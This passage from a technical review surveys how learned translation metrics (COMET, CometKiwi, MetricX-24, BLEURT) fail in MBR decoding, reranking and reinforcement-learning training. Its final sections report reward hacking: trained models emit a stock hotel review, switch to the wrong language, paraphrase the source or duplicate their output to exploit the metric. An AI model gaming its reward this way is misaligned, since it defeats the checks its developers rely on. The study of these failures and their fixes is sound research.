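| MBR with COMET (direct assessments) | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
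| MBR with COMET (MQM) | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |

The counting method is crude enough to treat "15" and "fifteen" as a mismatch, and even a second human translation scores below 80 on names, so only the differences between rows mean much. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore checked every apparent number error by hand. False alarms made up about 3% of all numbers, whichever metric was used to choose the output. Genuine errors made up 4.4% with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the first version of COMET and 16.6% with the MQM version.

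Random samples contain more mistakes than beam search output to begin with, so beam search is not quite a fair comparison. Comparing the metrics with each other is fairer, since they were all used to choose from samples of the same model. In that comparison, COMET was clearly worse for numbers and German names, but its direct-assessment version did about as well as BLEU for English names.

The MQM version's poor result is surprising because MQM ratings are the more careful kind. MBR decoding itself is part of the cause. When Amrhein and Sennrich chose the sample closest to two human translations instead of to the other samples, the MQM version's number scores rose to 91.4 for German into English and 86.0 for English into German. Flawed pseudo-references, which were absent from COMET's training data, thus account for about two-thirds of this version's shortfall against beam search in the first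 direction and half in the second. The direct-assessment version's scores barely changed, at 90.8 and 88.8, so its weakness with numbers does not depend on pseudo-references.

Counts like these show that a metric has a blind spot, but not how much it lowers overall quality. A decoder that produces more wrong years may also produce fewer garbled sentences, and only human raters can weigh one against the other. The method is also limited to errors that someone thinks to count. Amrhein and Sennrich saw some reversed negations and nonsensical German compounds, but did not measure how common they were.

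### Inserting one error at a time

Earlier tests had not found this fault in COMET. In an exercise at WMT 2021, it usually scored a correct translation higher than the same translation with a number swapped. But real candidates differ in many ways at once, so the penalty for a wrong number must also be large enough to outweigh the other differences.

Amrhein and Sennrich measured that size as follows.

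1. Keep the 100 samples as pseudo-references.
2. Take the human reference as a candidate and compute its average COMET score.
3. Change one thing in it: add, delete or replace a digit in a number, or swap the whole number.
4. Compute the score again and record the drop.
5. Do the same with letters in names and in random nouns, and with whole names and nouns.

Averaged over all the changes and both directions, the score from the direct-assessment version of COMET fell by 0.037 for numbers, 0.068 for names and 0.232 for nouns. A stray letter in an English noun lowered the score by 0.255 and a stray digit in a number by only 0.047, although most readers would understand the misspelled noun and believe the wrong number. BLEU scores, by contrast, fell more for numbers and names than for nouns.

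The scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, so small differences in wording could easily affect the score more than a wrong number does.

Suppose 10 of 100 candidate translations have one wrong digit, and all the scores, before any penalty for that error, follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a wrong digit lowers the score by 0.024, the measured figure for replacing a digit in English, decoding selects one of those ten about 6% of the time, compared with 10% if there were no penalty. If the penalty were 0.270, the figure for replacing a letter in a noun, decoding would select one of them less than once in 10,000 sentences. Yet with either penalty, the metric would pass a test that compares two translations differing only in the digit.

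Amrhein and Sennrich repeated the test with human translations as the references and beam search output as the candidate. All the drops grew, to 0.068, 0.123 and 0.360, but changing a number still lowered the score less than a fifth as much as changing a noun.

### Retraining COMET on synthetic errors

COMET may miss wrong numbers because its training data contained too few of them. To test this, Amrhein and Sennrich took rated translations between German and English from the training data, inserted errors in numbers and names, and subtracted a fixed penalty from each human rating. This added about 61,000 examples to the original 640,000. They trained three models, with penalties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations of the ratings.

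With the largest penalty, the average drop in score for a changed number rose from 0.037 to 0.393, more than for a changed noun (0.337). Replacing a single digit still lowered the score less than replacing a letter in a noun. Although the drop for a changed number grew about tenfold, the correlation with human ratings of whole systems, the usual measure of a metric's accuracy, changed by only 0.006 on average. This is the study's best evidence that a metric can have a fault of this kind that correlation doesn't reveal.

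Decoding with the retrained metric improved the output much less than the tenfold change might suggest. Number scores rose from 90.3 to 92.7 for German into English and from 89.1 to 90.2 for English into German. Name scores rose from 65.3 to 66.5 and from 54.2 to 60.5, respectively. All four scores stayed below those of beam search. The paper concludes that the retrained metric still cannot beat the overlap metrics. This is slightly too harsh, because the retrained metric beat chrF++ on numbers and BLEU on names for German into English. Raising the share of synthetic examples above 10% did not help further.

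Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the pretrained language model inside COMET represents different numbers in nearly the same way, which makes them hard to separate through later training. Another possible reason is that each synthetic example added only one error to a finished translation, whereas a decoder has to weigh a wrong number against all the other faults in a random sample.

### The same faults in newer metrics

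These experiments used translation models and metrics that are now several generations old. Developers responded quickly to the findings. *BLEU Meets COMET* (2023) treats numbers and names as COMET's main weaknesses and compares training on synthetic errors with combining COMET and overlap metrics. *xCOMET* (2023) also tests a later metric on swapped numbers, swapped names and negation errors. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 show how much of the problem remains. They control the error or the length directly instead of letting a decoder choose the output, so they measure how a metric scores a fault but not how often the fault would appear in the chosen output.

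Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection*, had two translation experts build 1,850 test pairs from 1,212 correct Greek translations of English sentences. Each pair contains a correct translation and a copy with one inserted error. The researchers tested a 2022 version of the QE metric CometKiwi and five general models that turn sentences into vectors and compare the translation's vector with the source's. The table gives the share of pairs in which the correct translation scored higher, and CometKiwi's average margin.

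| Inserted error | CometKiwi | CometKiwi's margin | Five general models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 99% | 0.120 | 81–93% |
| Name | 99% | 0.113 | 93–99% |
| Number | 89% | 0.015 | 97–99% |
| Tense or aspect | 83% | 0.011 | 47–71% |
| Date or time | 72% | 0.003 | 93–100% |

Replaced names were no longer a problem here, but wrong numbers were, and wrong dates were a bigger one. CometKiwi scored the wrong date higher in 21 of 75 pairs. When it scored the right number higher, the margin was usually small, and small margins let wrong digits win in the invented pool. The last column also suggests that pretrained models can tell numbers apart. One of the five models, Jina Embeddings v3, belongs to the same family of language models as COMET's own, and it ranked 97% of the number pairs correctly. The information seems to be available, but training on human ratings may lead the metric to give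 it little weight.

*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports a less reassuring result for names. It tests metrics by corrupting the reference and leaving the candidate unchanged, which matters for MBR decoding because the pseudo-references often contain errors. When names in the reference were swapped, two large recent metrics, xCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL, scored the candidate higher than before in 27% and 23% of segments, respectively. I would not rely on these figures, because chrF rose by 43 points out of 100 on the same items, and putting a wrong name into a reference should reduce its overlap with a candidate. Something else about the altered references probably changed as well.

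The finding that learned metrics penalise the wrong language too little is better supported, because two studies reached it with different methods. When Kim and colleagues replaced the reference with a translation into a third language, MetricX-24-XXL's score fell by 0.8 points on average, compared with 7.1 when they replaced it with an unrelated sentence in the right language. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) changed the candidates instead, and found that MetricX-24 failed to penalise output in modern Chinese where English was required.

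Quinjica and colleagues tested 1,031 pairs with one error each. MetricX-24 was the most sensitive metric overall and responded strongly to wrong pronouns and missing objects. No metric reliably detected a wrong tense or a wrong title, such as "king" for "duke". Their scale measures each penalty relative to the metric's average over all their changes, so a negative value may mean only that the penalty was smaller than usual, not that the metric scored the error higher.

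Length bias also persists in learned metrics. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) joined consecutive segments of high-quality human translations into longer passages. On a 100-point scale, going from one segment to five lowered MetricX-24's quality estimation (QE) score by 4 to 8 points, depending on the language, and CometKiwi's by 1.5 to 5.6. The researchers attribute MetricX-24's bias to its training data, which has few long passages without errors. Larger versions of MetricX-24 did no better on a related test of length preference. Training the metric to predict errors per unit of length did reduce the penalty on passages of more than three segments.

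A second experiment is closer to a decoder's task because it compares translations of the same text. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,759 pairs of translations that differed in length and that two professional raters had independently judged equal in quality. An unbiased metric would score the shorter translation higher half the time. MetricX-24 did so in 56% of pairs from English and 52% into English, and CometKiwi in 50% and 60%, respectively. For Japanese into English, CometKiwi's figure was 76%. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a general language model that they prompted to mark errors, scored the shorter translation higher in only 41% of pairs from English and 42% into English. Replacing a learned metric with a language model as the scorer could therefore make output slightly too long instead of slightly too short, much as changing one setting of chrF did in 2021.

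## Human ratings of translations chosen by a metric

### The early case for metric-driven decoding

In 2022, two research groups had people rate translations chosen by learned metrics, and both concluded that this decoding method beats beam search.

In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2022), Freitag, Grangier and colleagues trained 375-million-parameter models to translate between English and German. They drew 1,000 unmodified samples for each sentence of a news test set and ran MBR decoding with BLEU, chrF, two versions of BLEURT, and YiSi, which compares words through their embeddings and uses no human ratings. Nine professional translators marked the errors in the output. The table gives the resulting MQM scores, where lower is better.

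| Translation | English–German | German–English |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 0.388 | 0.447 |
| Beam search | 2.030 | 0.345 |
| MBR with BLEU | 1.855 | 0.323 |
| MBR with chrF | 2.139 | 0.380 |
| MBR with YiSi | 2.445 | 0.307 |
| MBR with BLEURT, older version | 1.571 | 0.302 |
| MBR with BLEURT, newer version | 1.661 | 0.272 |

For English into German, both versions of BLEURT beat beam search by a statistically significant margin, and the older one closed 28% of the gap to the human translation. With the newer version, major mistranslations fell from 70 to 58, omissions from 18 to 7 and awkward phrasings from 66 to 46. The BLEU score dropped from 34.3 to 25.4 at the same time, so anyone relying on word overlap would have rejected the better system. For German into English, beam search already averaged only about one minor error in three sentences, and none of the metrics improved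 on it significantly. (The human translation came last there because it contained some critical errors.)

In two further tests in the same paper, professionals' ratings disagreed with the metrics. The professionals scored each segment from 0 to 6, where higher is better. MBR decoding with the newer BLEURT raised the average from 4.47 to 4.67 for the full model, but lowered it from 4.31 to 3.55 for a model a quarter of the size. The smaller model's BLEURT score against a human reference still rose slightly, from 69.7 to 70.5.

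QE reranking did badly even with the full model's samples. Translations chosen by the 2020 version of COMET-QE averaged 4.05 and those chosen by the 2021 version averaged 3.44, compared with 4.47 for beam search. Each version scored its own choices well above a human translation. Some of the chosen texts were unrelated to the source sentence. Freitag and colleagues point out that raw samples include such texts and that QE reranking has no check against them.

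*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* covered more ways of choosing a translation. Its large models came from a winning 2019 WMT entry, and its small ones were trained on just over 200,000 sentence pairs. QE reranking chose from 200 candidates and MBR decoding from 50. One method combined four QE metrics with the translation model's probability, using weights tuned to maximise COMET on other sentences. Annotators rated the translations from 1 to 5. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over beam search.

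| Method | English–German, large | English–Russian, large | English–German, small | English–French, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| COMET-QE alone | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| MBR with COMET | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79* | 4.05* |
| Weighted QE metrics | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90* | 4.05* |
| Weighted QE metrics, then MBR | 4.30 | 3.72* | 3.83* | 4.09* |

In all four tests, reranking with COMET-QE alone raised the COMET score but lowered the human rating. MBR decoding with COMET helped the small models but made no significant difference to the large ones. An MQM evaluation of the large models' output gave similar results. The weighted metrics raised the English–Russian score from 79.8 to 86.0 (higher is better), while MBR decoding with COMET reached 83.7, which was not a significant gain. For English–German, MBR decoding with COMET scored 94.4, slightly below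 beam search at 95.7.

In the paper's human ratings, a combination of metrics did at least as well as beam search in every case, but a single metric helped reliably only when the translation model was weak. The abstract makes the broader claim that choosing by metrics "consistently outperforms" the search for the most probable translation. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (March 2025) still cited this study and others from 2022 and 2023 for the statement that decoding with quality metrics consistently beats greedy decoding in human evaluations, although a larger test had by then contradicted it.

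### Single metrics against greedy decoding

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024), Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag repeated the comparison with a large language model, Gemini 1.0 Pro. Freitag had also led the BLEURT study.

1. Draw 128 translations of each source segment by epsilon sampling.
2. Choose one of the 128 with a single metric, by MBR decoding or QE reranking, or with a combination of metrics.
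3. Produce a greedy translation of the same segment for comparison.
4. Have a rater mark the errors in each translation under MQM, for 400 source segments in each of six language pairs.

Choosing translations with a single metric raised their scores on neural metrics, including metrics not used to choose them. But in human ratings, the chosen translations were not generally better than greedy ones, despite the extra computation, and in some language pairs they were significantly worse.

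A single metric may lose to greedy decoding because the pool contains no better translation or because the metric fails to select one. Combinations of metrics selected from the same kind of pool and did beat greedy decoding, so better translations were available and the single metrics had failed to select them.

In one of the paper's examples, two metrics favoured a mistranslation of a seller's message, so checking the first metric against the second would not have caught the error. Learned metrics often start from related pretrained language models and train on the same WMT ratings, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who read the translation separately.

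### Averaging ranks across several metrics

The remedy that worked in this study is simple. Each metric ranks all the candidates, and the decoder returns the candidate with the best average rank. With *K* metrics, and *r*ₖ(*y*) for the position of candidate *y* in the ranking by metric *k*, the choice is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y \in C} \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(y).$$

Using ranks avoids the problem that metrics use different scales. COMET scores mostly fall between 0 and 1, while MetricX predicts an error score from 0 to 25, so MetricX would almost entirely determine a plain average of the scores.

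The seller's message shows what the method can and cannot repair. The ranks below are invented. Metrics 1 and 2 rank the mistranslation first among 128 candidates and a correct translation lower.

| | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Metric 4 | Metric 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 1 | 1 | 40 | 25 | 31 | 19.6 |
| Correct translation | 9 | 12 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 6.2 |

With only the first two metrics, the mistranslation would win with an average rank of 1 against 10.5. The other three reverse the result because they do not have the same fault. If they had a milder form of it and ranked the mistranslation 4th, 6th and 3rd, its average rank would be 3.0 and it would win again. Averaging ranks, like averaging scores, removes only the errors that the metrics do not share.

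Ranks also discard the size of the differences between scores, so a metric can do no more than put a candidate first or last. This helps when one metric wildly overrates a strange candidate, because the other metrics can easily outweigh it. But it hurts when one metric correctly detects a disastrous error. If four metrics rank a translation in the wrong language first and a fifth ranks it 128th, its average rank is 26.4, and it would still beat a sound translation that all five ranked 30th.

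The weighted reranker from 2022 also combined metrics, and people rated its translations above those from beam search in all four tests. Unlike rank averaging, it used weights, which were tuned with COMET. The tuning can therefore give more weight to QE metrics that share COMET's errors. An equal average avoids that risk but counts a poor metric as much as a good one.

The success of these combinations fits the expectation that metrics of different designs cancel more of each other's errors than the eight retrained copies of COMET that Kamigaito and colleagues averaged. Computation limits how many metrics a system can combine, since each extra metric used for MBR decoding adds 16,384 comparisons for a pool of 128 candidates.

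### Why a stronger model might gain less

Kovacs and colleagues offer two explanations for the conflict with the earlier studies. One is that their translation model was much stronger. Metrics easily distinguish fluent translations from garbled ones, but a strong model seldom produces garbled ones, and the remaining differences between candidates may be smaller than the metric's errors.

This could turn a gain into a loss even if the metric stays the same. Suppose the quality of a model's samples is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the greedy translation is better than the average sample by σ, and the metric's errors have a standard deviation of 1 for every model. If the decoder takes the highest-scoring of 128 samples, its choice is better than the average sample by an expected 2.59σ²/√(σ² + 1), where 2.59 is the expected maximum of 128 standard normal draws.

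| Spread of quality, σ | Greedy translation | Chosen translation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.83 | +0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | +0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

Choosing with this metric is clearly worthwhile when the samples vary a lot, but greedy decoding does better when they vary a quarter as much. Halving the metric's error in the last row raises the chosen translation to 0.29, which puts it ahead of the greedy one again, but this would require averaging four metrics with independent errors. The human ratings of Gemini's translations show the same pattern, although the real sizes of σ and of the metrics' errors are unknown.

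The earlier results partly fit this explanation. In the BLEURT study, the significant gain came in the translation direction where beam search made more errors. In *Quality-Aware Decoding*, the small models benefited most. The one significant gain for a large model on the five-point scale was in translation into Russian, where its beam search output was much worse than it was into German.

The smaller model in the BLEURT study is an exception, because MBR decoding made its translations worse. The likely cause is unmodified sampling, since a weak model's raw samples can be too poor to be much use as candidates or pseudo-references. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* also reports that reranking such samples usually gave much lower automatic scores than beam search. Its small models did well when the candidates came from beam search instead. Metrics may therefore help least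 when the samples are very bad or nearly all good.

### Fluency gained at the cost of accuracy

The other explanation is that decoding with a metric makes translations more fluent but less accurate. This is plausible because, in the experiments with inserted errors, a wrong date or number lowered CometKiwi and COMET scores very little. A decoder that picks the most fluent of 128 candidates could easily choose one with such an error.

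In the 2022 MQM counts for English into German, by contrast, mistranslations and omissions fell along with awkward phrasing. But with the large models in *Quality-Aware Decoding*, the two methods that used weighted QE metrics made more word-choice errors than beam search for the same language pair, though far fewer register errors, such as the wrong form of "you". For English into Russian, where beam search was weaker, they made only about half as many word-choice errors as beam search and hardly any more errors of other types.

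The two explanations may therefore describe one process. A weaker model makes gross errors of meaning that a metric detects, so choosing by the metric improves both accuracy and fluency. A stronger model's meaning errors are subtler and its candidates differ more in style, so the metric mostly chooses on style. Testing this would require separate accuracy and fluency ratings for models of several strengths, with the metric and sampling method held fixed.

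### How far the Gemini result reaches

The study used one translation model, now several generations old. The results show that decoding with a single metric can fail for a strong model, but the effect could be larger or smaller for a model with different weaknesses or less accurate greedy translations.

Only one rater judged each item, and MQM ratings of the same translation vary between raters. Random differences in strictness largely average out over 400 segments, but a preference that most raters share does not. For example, if professional translators tend to mark free but correct wording as an error, they will penalise any method that moves away from the most literal translation.

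The sample size matters more for the language pairs where the study found no difference. If the difference between the MQM scores of two translations of a segment has a standard deviation of 4 points, the average over 400 segments has a standard error of 0.2, and a difference of less than about 0.4 will usually not be significant. The gains from BLEURT in 2022 were 0.37 and 0.46. The study could therefore have missed a modest real gain over greedy decoding. The language pairs where a single metric did significantly worse are stronger evidence, because a small sample is unlikely to explain those results.

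### Reranking with up to 1,024 candidates

If a metric's errors do more harm in a larger pool of candidate translations, human ratings should stop rising, or fall, at some pool size. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) increased the pool from 1 to 1,024 candidates for five sizes of Qwen2.5, a general language model, and used the 2022 version of CometKiwi to choose from each pool. For English into Japanese, four bilingual annotators rated 50 segments per model size on the 100-point scale of Error Span Annotation.

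| Parameters | One candidate | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

Every model improved, and with 1,024 candidates, each of the four smaller models scored higher than a single translation from the next larger one. The largest model's chosen translations scored 73.5, slightly above the human reference. A single QE metric produced these large gains, although metrics of the same type had lowered human ratings in both studies from 2022.

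But this comparison is easier for the metric than the one with Gemini, because the single candidate is a random sample, drawn at a temperature of 1 from the most probable 95% of the distribution at each step. Greedy decoding usually gives a better translation than random sampling, especially with a small model, so part of the gain only makes up for the loss from sampling. In the calculation above, the metric's choice is better than the average sample even in the row where it is worse than the greedy translation. If stronger models produce less varied samples, that could also explain why the gains fall from about 20 points to about 5.

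With 50 segments per model and no significance tests, the gains for the two largest models are uncertain. The 7-billion-parameter model's single translations scored below those of the 3-billion-parameter model, which suggests that chance affects these averages noticeably.

The ratings also don't show which pool size is best, because people rated only the outputs for one candidate and for 1,024. BLEU and chrF++ rose until about 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly, while the learned metrics kept rising up to 1,024. Tan and colleagues conclude from the human ratings that overlap scores underestimate the benefit of reranking. That is right for one candidate against 1,024, but quality could have peaked at 32 and then fallen without changing either number in the table. Ratings at 32 and 256 candidates would show whether the candidates beyond 32 helped.

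### An Icelandic sentence that ended up in Chinese

A large pool clearly harmed translation from English into Icelandic, a language the Qwen models handle poorly. As the pool grew, ChrF++ fell substantially for every model except the largest, while scores from learned metrics kept rising. Tan and colleagues give the example of a sentence about prison oversight.

| Candidates | CometKiwi score | Chosen translation |
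|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.298 | Garbled Icelandic |
| 16 | 0.357 | Garbled Icelandic with some English |
| 64 | 0.361 | Garbled Icelandic |
| 256 | 0.414 | Garbled Icelandic with a long passage in Chinese |
| 1,024 | 0.804 | Almost entirely Chinese |

The Chinese text conveys the English source fairly well. CometKiwi compares the meaning of a translation with that of the source but is not given the target language, so a good translation into the wrong language can score far above a bad one into the right language. The Chinese output is a real instance of the rare, overrated output in the three-output example. It appeared in the pool of 1,024 but not in the smaller pool of 64.

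People did not rate the Icelandic output, but an Icelandic reader could not have understood the Chinese text. The garbled alternatives would have been little help either, so for this sentence the loss in usefulness was smaller than the metric's error. The error matters more when the candidates include a passable Icelandic translation. An ensemble of metrics might not have prevented the error, because all the learned metrics that evaluated the Icelandic output failed to penalise it. A language identification program could reject the Chinese candidates before any metric scored them.

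### Stopping before the pool is full

Chen and colleagues compare full pools with smaller ones, a comparison missing from the Japanese ratings, but they use only automatic scores. Their method generates eight candidates at a time and stops when the best score changes by no more than 0.001 over a set number of batches. The table shows results for QE reranking with CometKiwi on the WMT24 test set. It compares a full pool of 512 candidates with the earliest stopping rule in their main results, which checks four batches at a time. A language model, Gemma 4, judges the translations by marking errors in the style of MQM, and scores closer to zero are better.

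| Translation model | chrF++, full pool | chrF++, early stop | Judge, full pool | Judge, early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 39.61 | 40.72 | −7.91 | −8.10 |
| TranslateGemma | 43.59 | 44.57 | −3.12 | −2.98 |
| Hy-MT2 | 47.67 | 48.77 | −2.37 | −2.03 |

Stopping early raised chrF++ for all three models. It also improved the judge's scores for the two models specialised in translation, but the judge's score for Qwen3, the weakest model, was slightly better with the full pool. By the judge's scores, stronger models gained more from stopping early, which fits the idea that a metric has less real improvement to find among a strong model's samples. The gain in chrF++ was about one point for every model, regardless of strength. With MBR decoding and COMET, stopping early barely changed Hy-MT2's scores: chrF++ was 49.85 instead of 49.86, and the judge's score was −1.78 instead of −1.79. MBR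 decoding compares each candidate with the other samples, which seems to have kept it from choosing the overrated ones.

Chen and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which makes odd candidates more common than in most systems, so choosing from the full pool may do more harm in their study than elsewhere. It is also unclear whether a large pool harms the translation of whole documents. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025) found no clear point at which a larger pool stopped helping, but lists the lack of human evaluation among its limitations.

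### Newer human tests

In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had people rate the accuracy, fluency and style of Qwen3-32B's translations separately, for five languages. They compared two ways of generating a pool of 30 translations. Parallel sampling draws each translation independently, while sequential sampling shows the model its earlier translations and asks for a better one each time. A larger version of CometKiwi then chose from each pool.

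The annotators preferred the translation the metric chose from the sequential pool to the model's first translation on all three qualities. This does not show how much the metric contributed, because they also preferred the model's second attempt to its first when no metric was involved. And the first attempt was again a random sample at a temperature of 1.

When annotators compared the two chosen translations directly, they found the one from the sequential pool more fluent and better in style, but the one from the parallel pool more accurate. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model relies less on the source sentence as it keeps rewriting its own text. The same metric was used for both pools, so the difference began with the candidates. Selecting with the metric did not remove it, which is a milder form of the trade-off that Kovacs and colleagues described. The results also varied considerably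 between languages, and annotators rated the Dutch output lower than the Chinese.

The same group tested more directly how well the metrics choose translations. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) used existing human ratings of WMT25 entries for 198 texts translated from English into Chinese and 200 into Russian. For each text, they picked eight translations at random from up to 18 systems and checked how well each scorer reproduced the human ranking. Kendall's correlation, multiplied here by 100, is the percentage of translation pairs in the right order minus the percentage in the wrong order.

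| Scorer | Chinese | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Best QE metric (CometKiwi-23-XXL) | 5.2 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 16.7 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash, direct | 22.4 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.4, direct | 20.8 | 30.8 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 5.2 means that the metric put about 53 pairs in 100 in the right order. The QE metrics found the best of the eight translations between 11% and 18% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. The language models compared the translations in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders, and the translation with the most wins ranked first. Gemini-3.5-Flash did clearly better but still found the best translation only 20% of the time for Chinese and 36% for Russian.

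These candidates come from different systems rather than one model, and many of those systems had already used metrics to choose their output or training data. Such selection removes translations that the metrics score poorly and leaves a set with similar scores, so it could make metrics look less useful here than they would be on raw samples. But a decoder built on a strong model also has to find the best of several good translations, which is much the same task as in this test.

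For their WMT26 entry, Wu and colleagues replaced the QE metric with Gemini-3.5-Flash as judge. It chose between GPT-5.4's translations and its own, so a bias toward its own style could have affected the result. The paper gives no human ratings of the entry, which would be needed to detect such a bias.

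## Experiments that train a translation system on a metric

### Why training can reach outputs that sampling cannot

Picking the highest-scoring candidate leaves the translation model unchanged, but reinforcement learning uses the same scores as a reward to train the model. Most recent work on translation does this with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which repeats four steps.

1. Draw a group of translations of one source sentence, typically 8 to 32.
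2. Score each one with the metric.
3. Subtract the group's average from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation.
4. Adjust the model so that translations with a positive result become more probable and those with a negative result less probable.

Each new group of samples comes from the adjusted model, so small changes can accumulate. Suppose a strange output differs from the usual translation in ten places, each change has an independent 10% chance of appearing, and each one raises the metric's score a little. The original model would produce all ten together about once in 10 billion samples. But any particular change appears at least once in 57% of groups of eight samples, so training can make each change more common until the model usually produces all ten.

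Best-of-*N* can multiply an output's probability by at most *N*, and training has no such limit. The usual restraint is a penalty, with weight β, on the KL divergence from the original model. If training finds the best balance between the average score and this penalty, the new probabilities are

$$p_\beta(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{q(y)/\beta}.$$

If an absurd output has a probability of one in a billion before training but scores 0.12 higher than everything else, the trained model produces it 0.016% of the time with β = 0.01 and 96% of the time with β = 0.005. People have rated almost no outputs of this kind, so the metric's scores for them are untested.

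Dividing by the standard deviation also means that a group with scores between 0.800 and 0.807 can change the model as much as one with scores between 0.1 and 0.8. When the translations are about equally good, the update may therefore mostly follow the metric's errors. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, add 0.0001 to the standard deviation to avoid amplifying noise, but this has little effect unless the scores are almost identical.

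### The hotel review that suited every sentence

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained small models on human translations in six directions, then continued with minimum risk training, an older method than GRPO. For each sentence, they generated 12 outputs with beam search and shifted probability towards those that the metric scored well against the human reference. Each run used a single metric.

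Training an English-to-German model on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15% and cut its BLEU score to zero. The model had learnt to translate unrelated sentences as a clumsy German hotel review that praised the location and the helpful staff. Two versions of this review made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. BLEURT gave one of them 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you".

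Training on BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability a language model assigns it, also failed. When translating German into English, the system most often produced the word "Mallorca!" over and over.

In the 2022 human ratings, MBR decoding with BLEURT had beaten beam search for English into German. The comparison is inexact because the translation models differed, but it suggests that a metric can be good enough to choose among 1,000 samples and still be unsafe to train on.

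Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation training data, which would make such sentences easy for the model to produce. They suspect that BLEURT overrates these sentences because its own training data came partly from similar text, but they did not test this explanation by removing the reviews and retraining.

Other runs looked better. Training on BLEURT for translation into English also raised scores on other learned metrics. Training on COMET for English into German raised the score on UniTE, another learned metric, by about 10%, while BLEU fell by 15%. But COMET and UniTE start from the same pretrained language model, and the study found that metrics with a common starting model tend to move together, so the rise in UniTE is only weak evidence that the translations improved. No people rated the translations, which hardly matters for the hotel reviews but leaves it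 unclear whether training on COMET improved quality.

### Wrong languages and paraphrased sources

Three years later, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, found failures nearly as bad with MetricX-24. They wanted to improve translation into languages with few human translations, so they trained on 254,000 source sentences with no translations, across 1,016 translation directions. They used MetricX-24 as a QE metric and negated its error score, so that 0 was perfect and −25 was the worst.

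One test sentence, to be translated from English into Chinese, was about the founder of the doorbell company Ring. Three bad outputs received these scores.

| Output | MetricX-24 score |
|---|---|
| Chinese, with invented details | −3.70 |
| Japanese | −3.59 |
| English paraphrase of the source | −0.66 |

The paraphrase got a nearly perfect score even though it translated nothing. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, exploited the metric differently, by writing its translation twice with a label in between. MetricX-24 accepts input with or without a reference and receives all its texts joined together, so it apparently treated the second copy as a human reference that matched the first exactly. The small model did this in every output, but the larger models never did.

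The main experiments used LLaMAX3-8B, an open multilingual language model. Training it on MetricX-24 alone raised the share of its translations that were in the wrong language from 7.7% to 92.4%. The Icelandic reranking example showed the same kind of error, but there the Chinese output won only in the largest pool.

Liu and colleagues repaired the reward with two checks. A language identification program gives any output in the wrong language the minimum reward of −25. For the rest, the reward is

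$$r = \text{MetricX score} + 20F,$$

where *F* measures how well the words of the source and the translation match. A multilingual model pairs words with similar meanings. Precision is the share of words in the translation that have a partner, recall is the share in the source that do, and *F* combines them into a number between 0 and 1. If a 10-word source has a 20-word translation and only 10 of those words have partners, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and *F* is 0.67. The padding then costs 6.7 points of reward, far more than the point or so that MetricX-24 might add for it.

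The next table shows the effect of each part on translation from languages including English, Arabic and Swahili. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that splits text into word pieces the same way for every language. In the xCOMET scores, output in the wrong language counts as zero. The error rates and lengths come from a separate count.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
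| None (original model) | 7.7% | 83 tokens | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX-24 | 92.4% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| With language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| With both checks | 4.4% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

With the language check alone, xCOMET rose while spBLEU fell below the original model's score. The paper attributes this fall to excessive length (human references averaged 62 tokens), but the original model's translations were even longer, so length alone cannot explain it. Something else about the translations probably got worse without lowering the xCOMET score.

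Liu and colleagues chose the weight of 20 by spBLEU because training had optimised a learned metric directly and could have inflated the scores of learned metrics. On separate validation data, raising the weight from 0 to 20 increased spBLEU from 12.9 to 19.7 but slightly lowered both learned metrics' scores. At 25, all three scores were worse than at 20.

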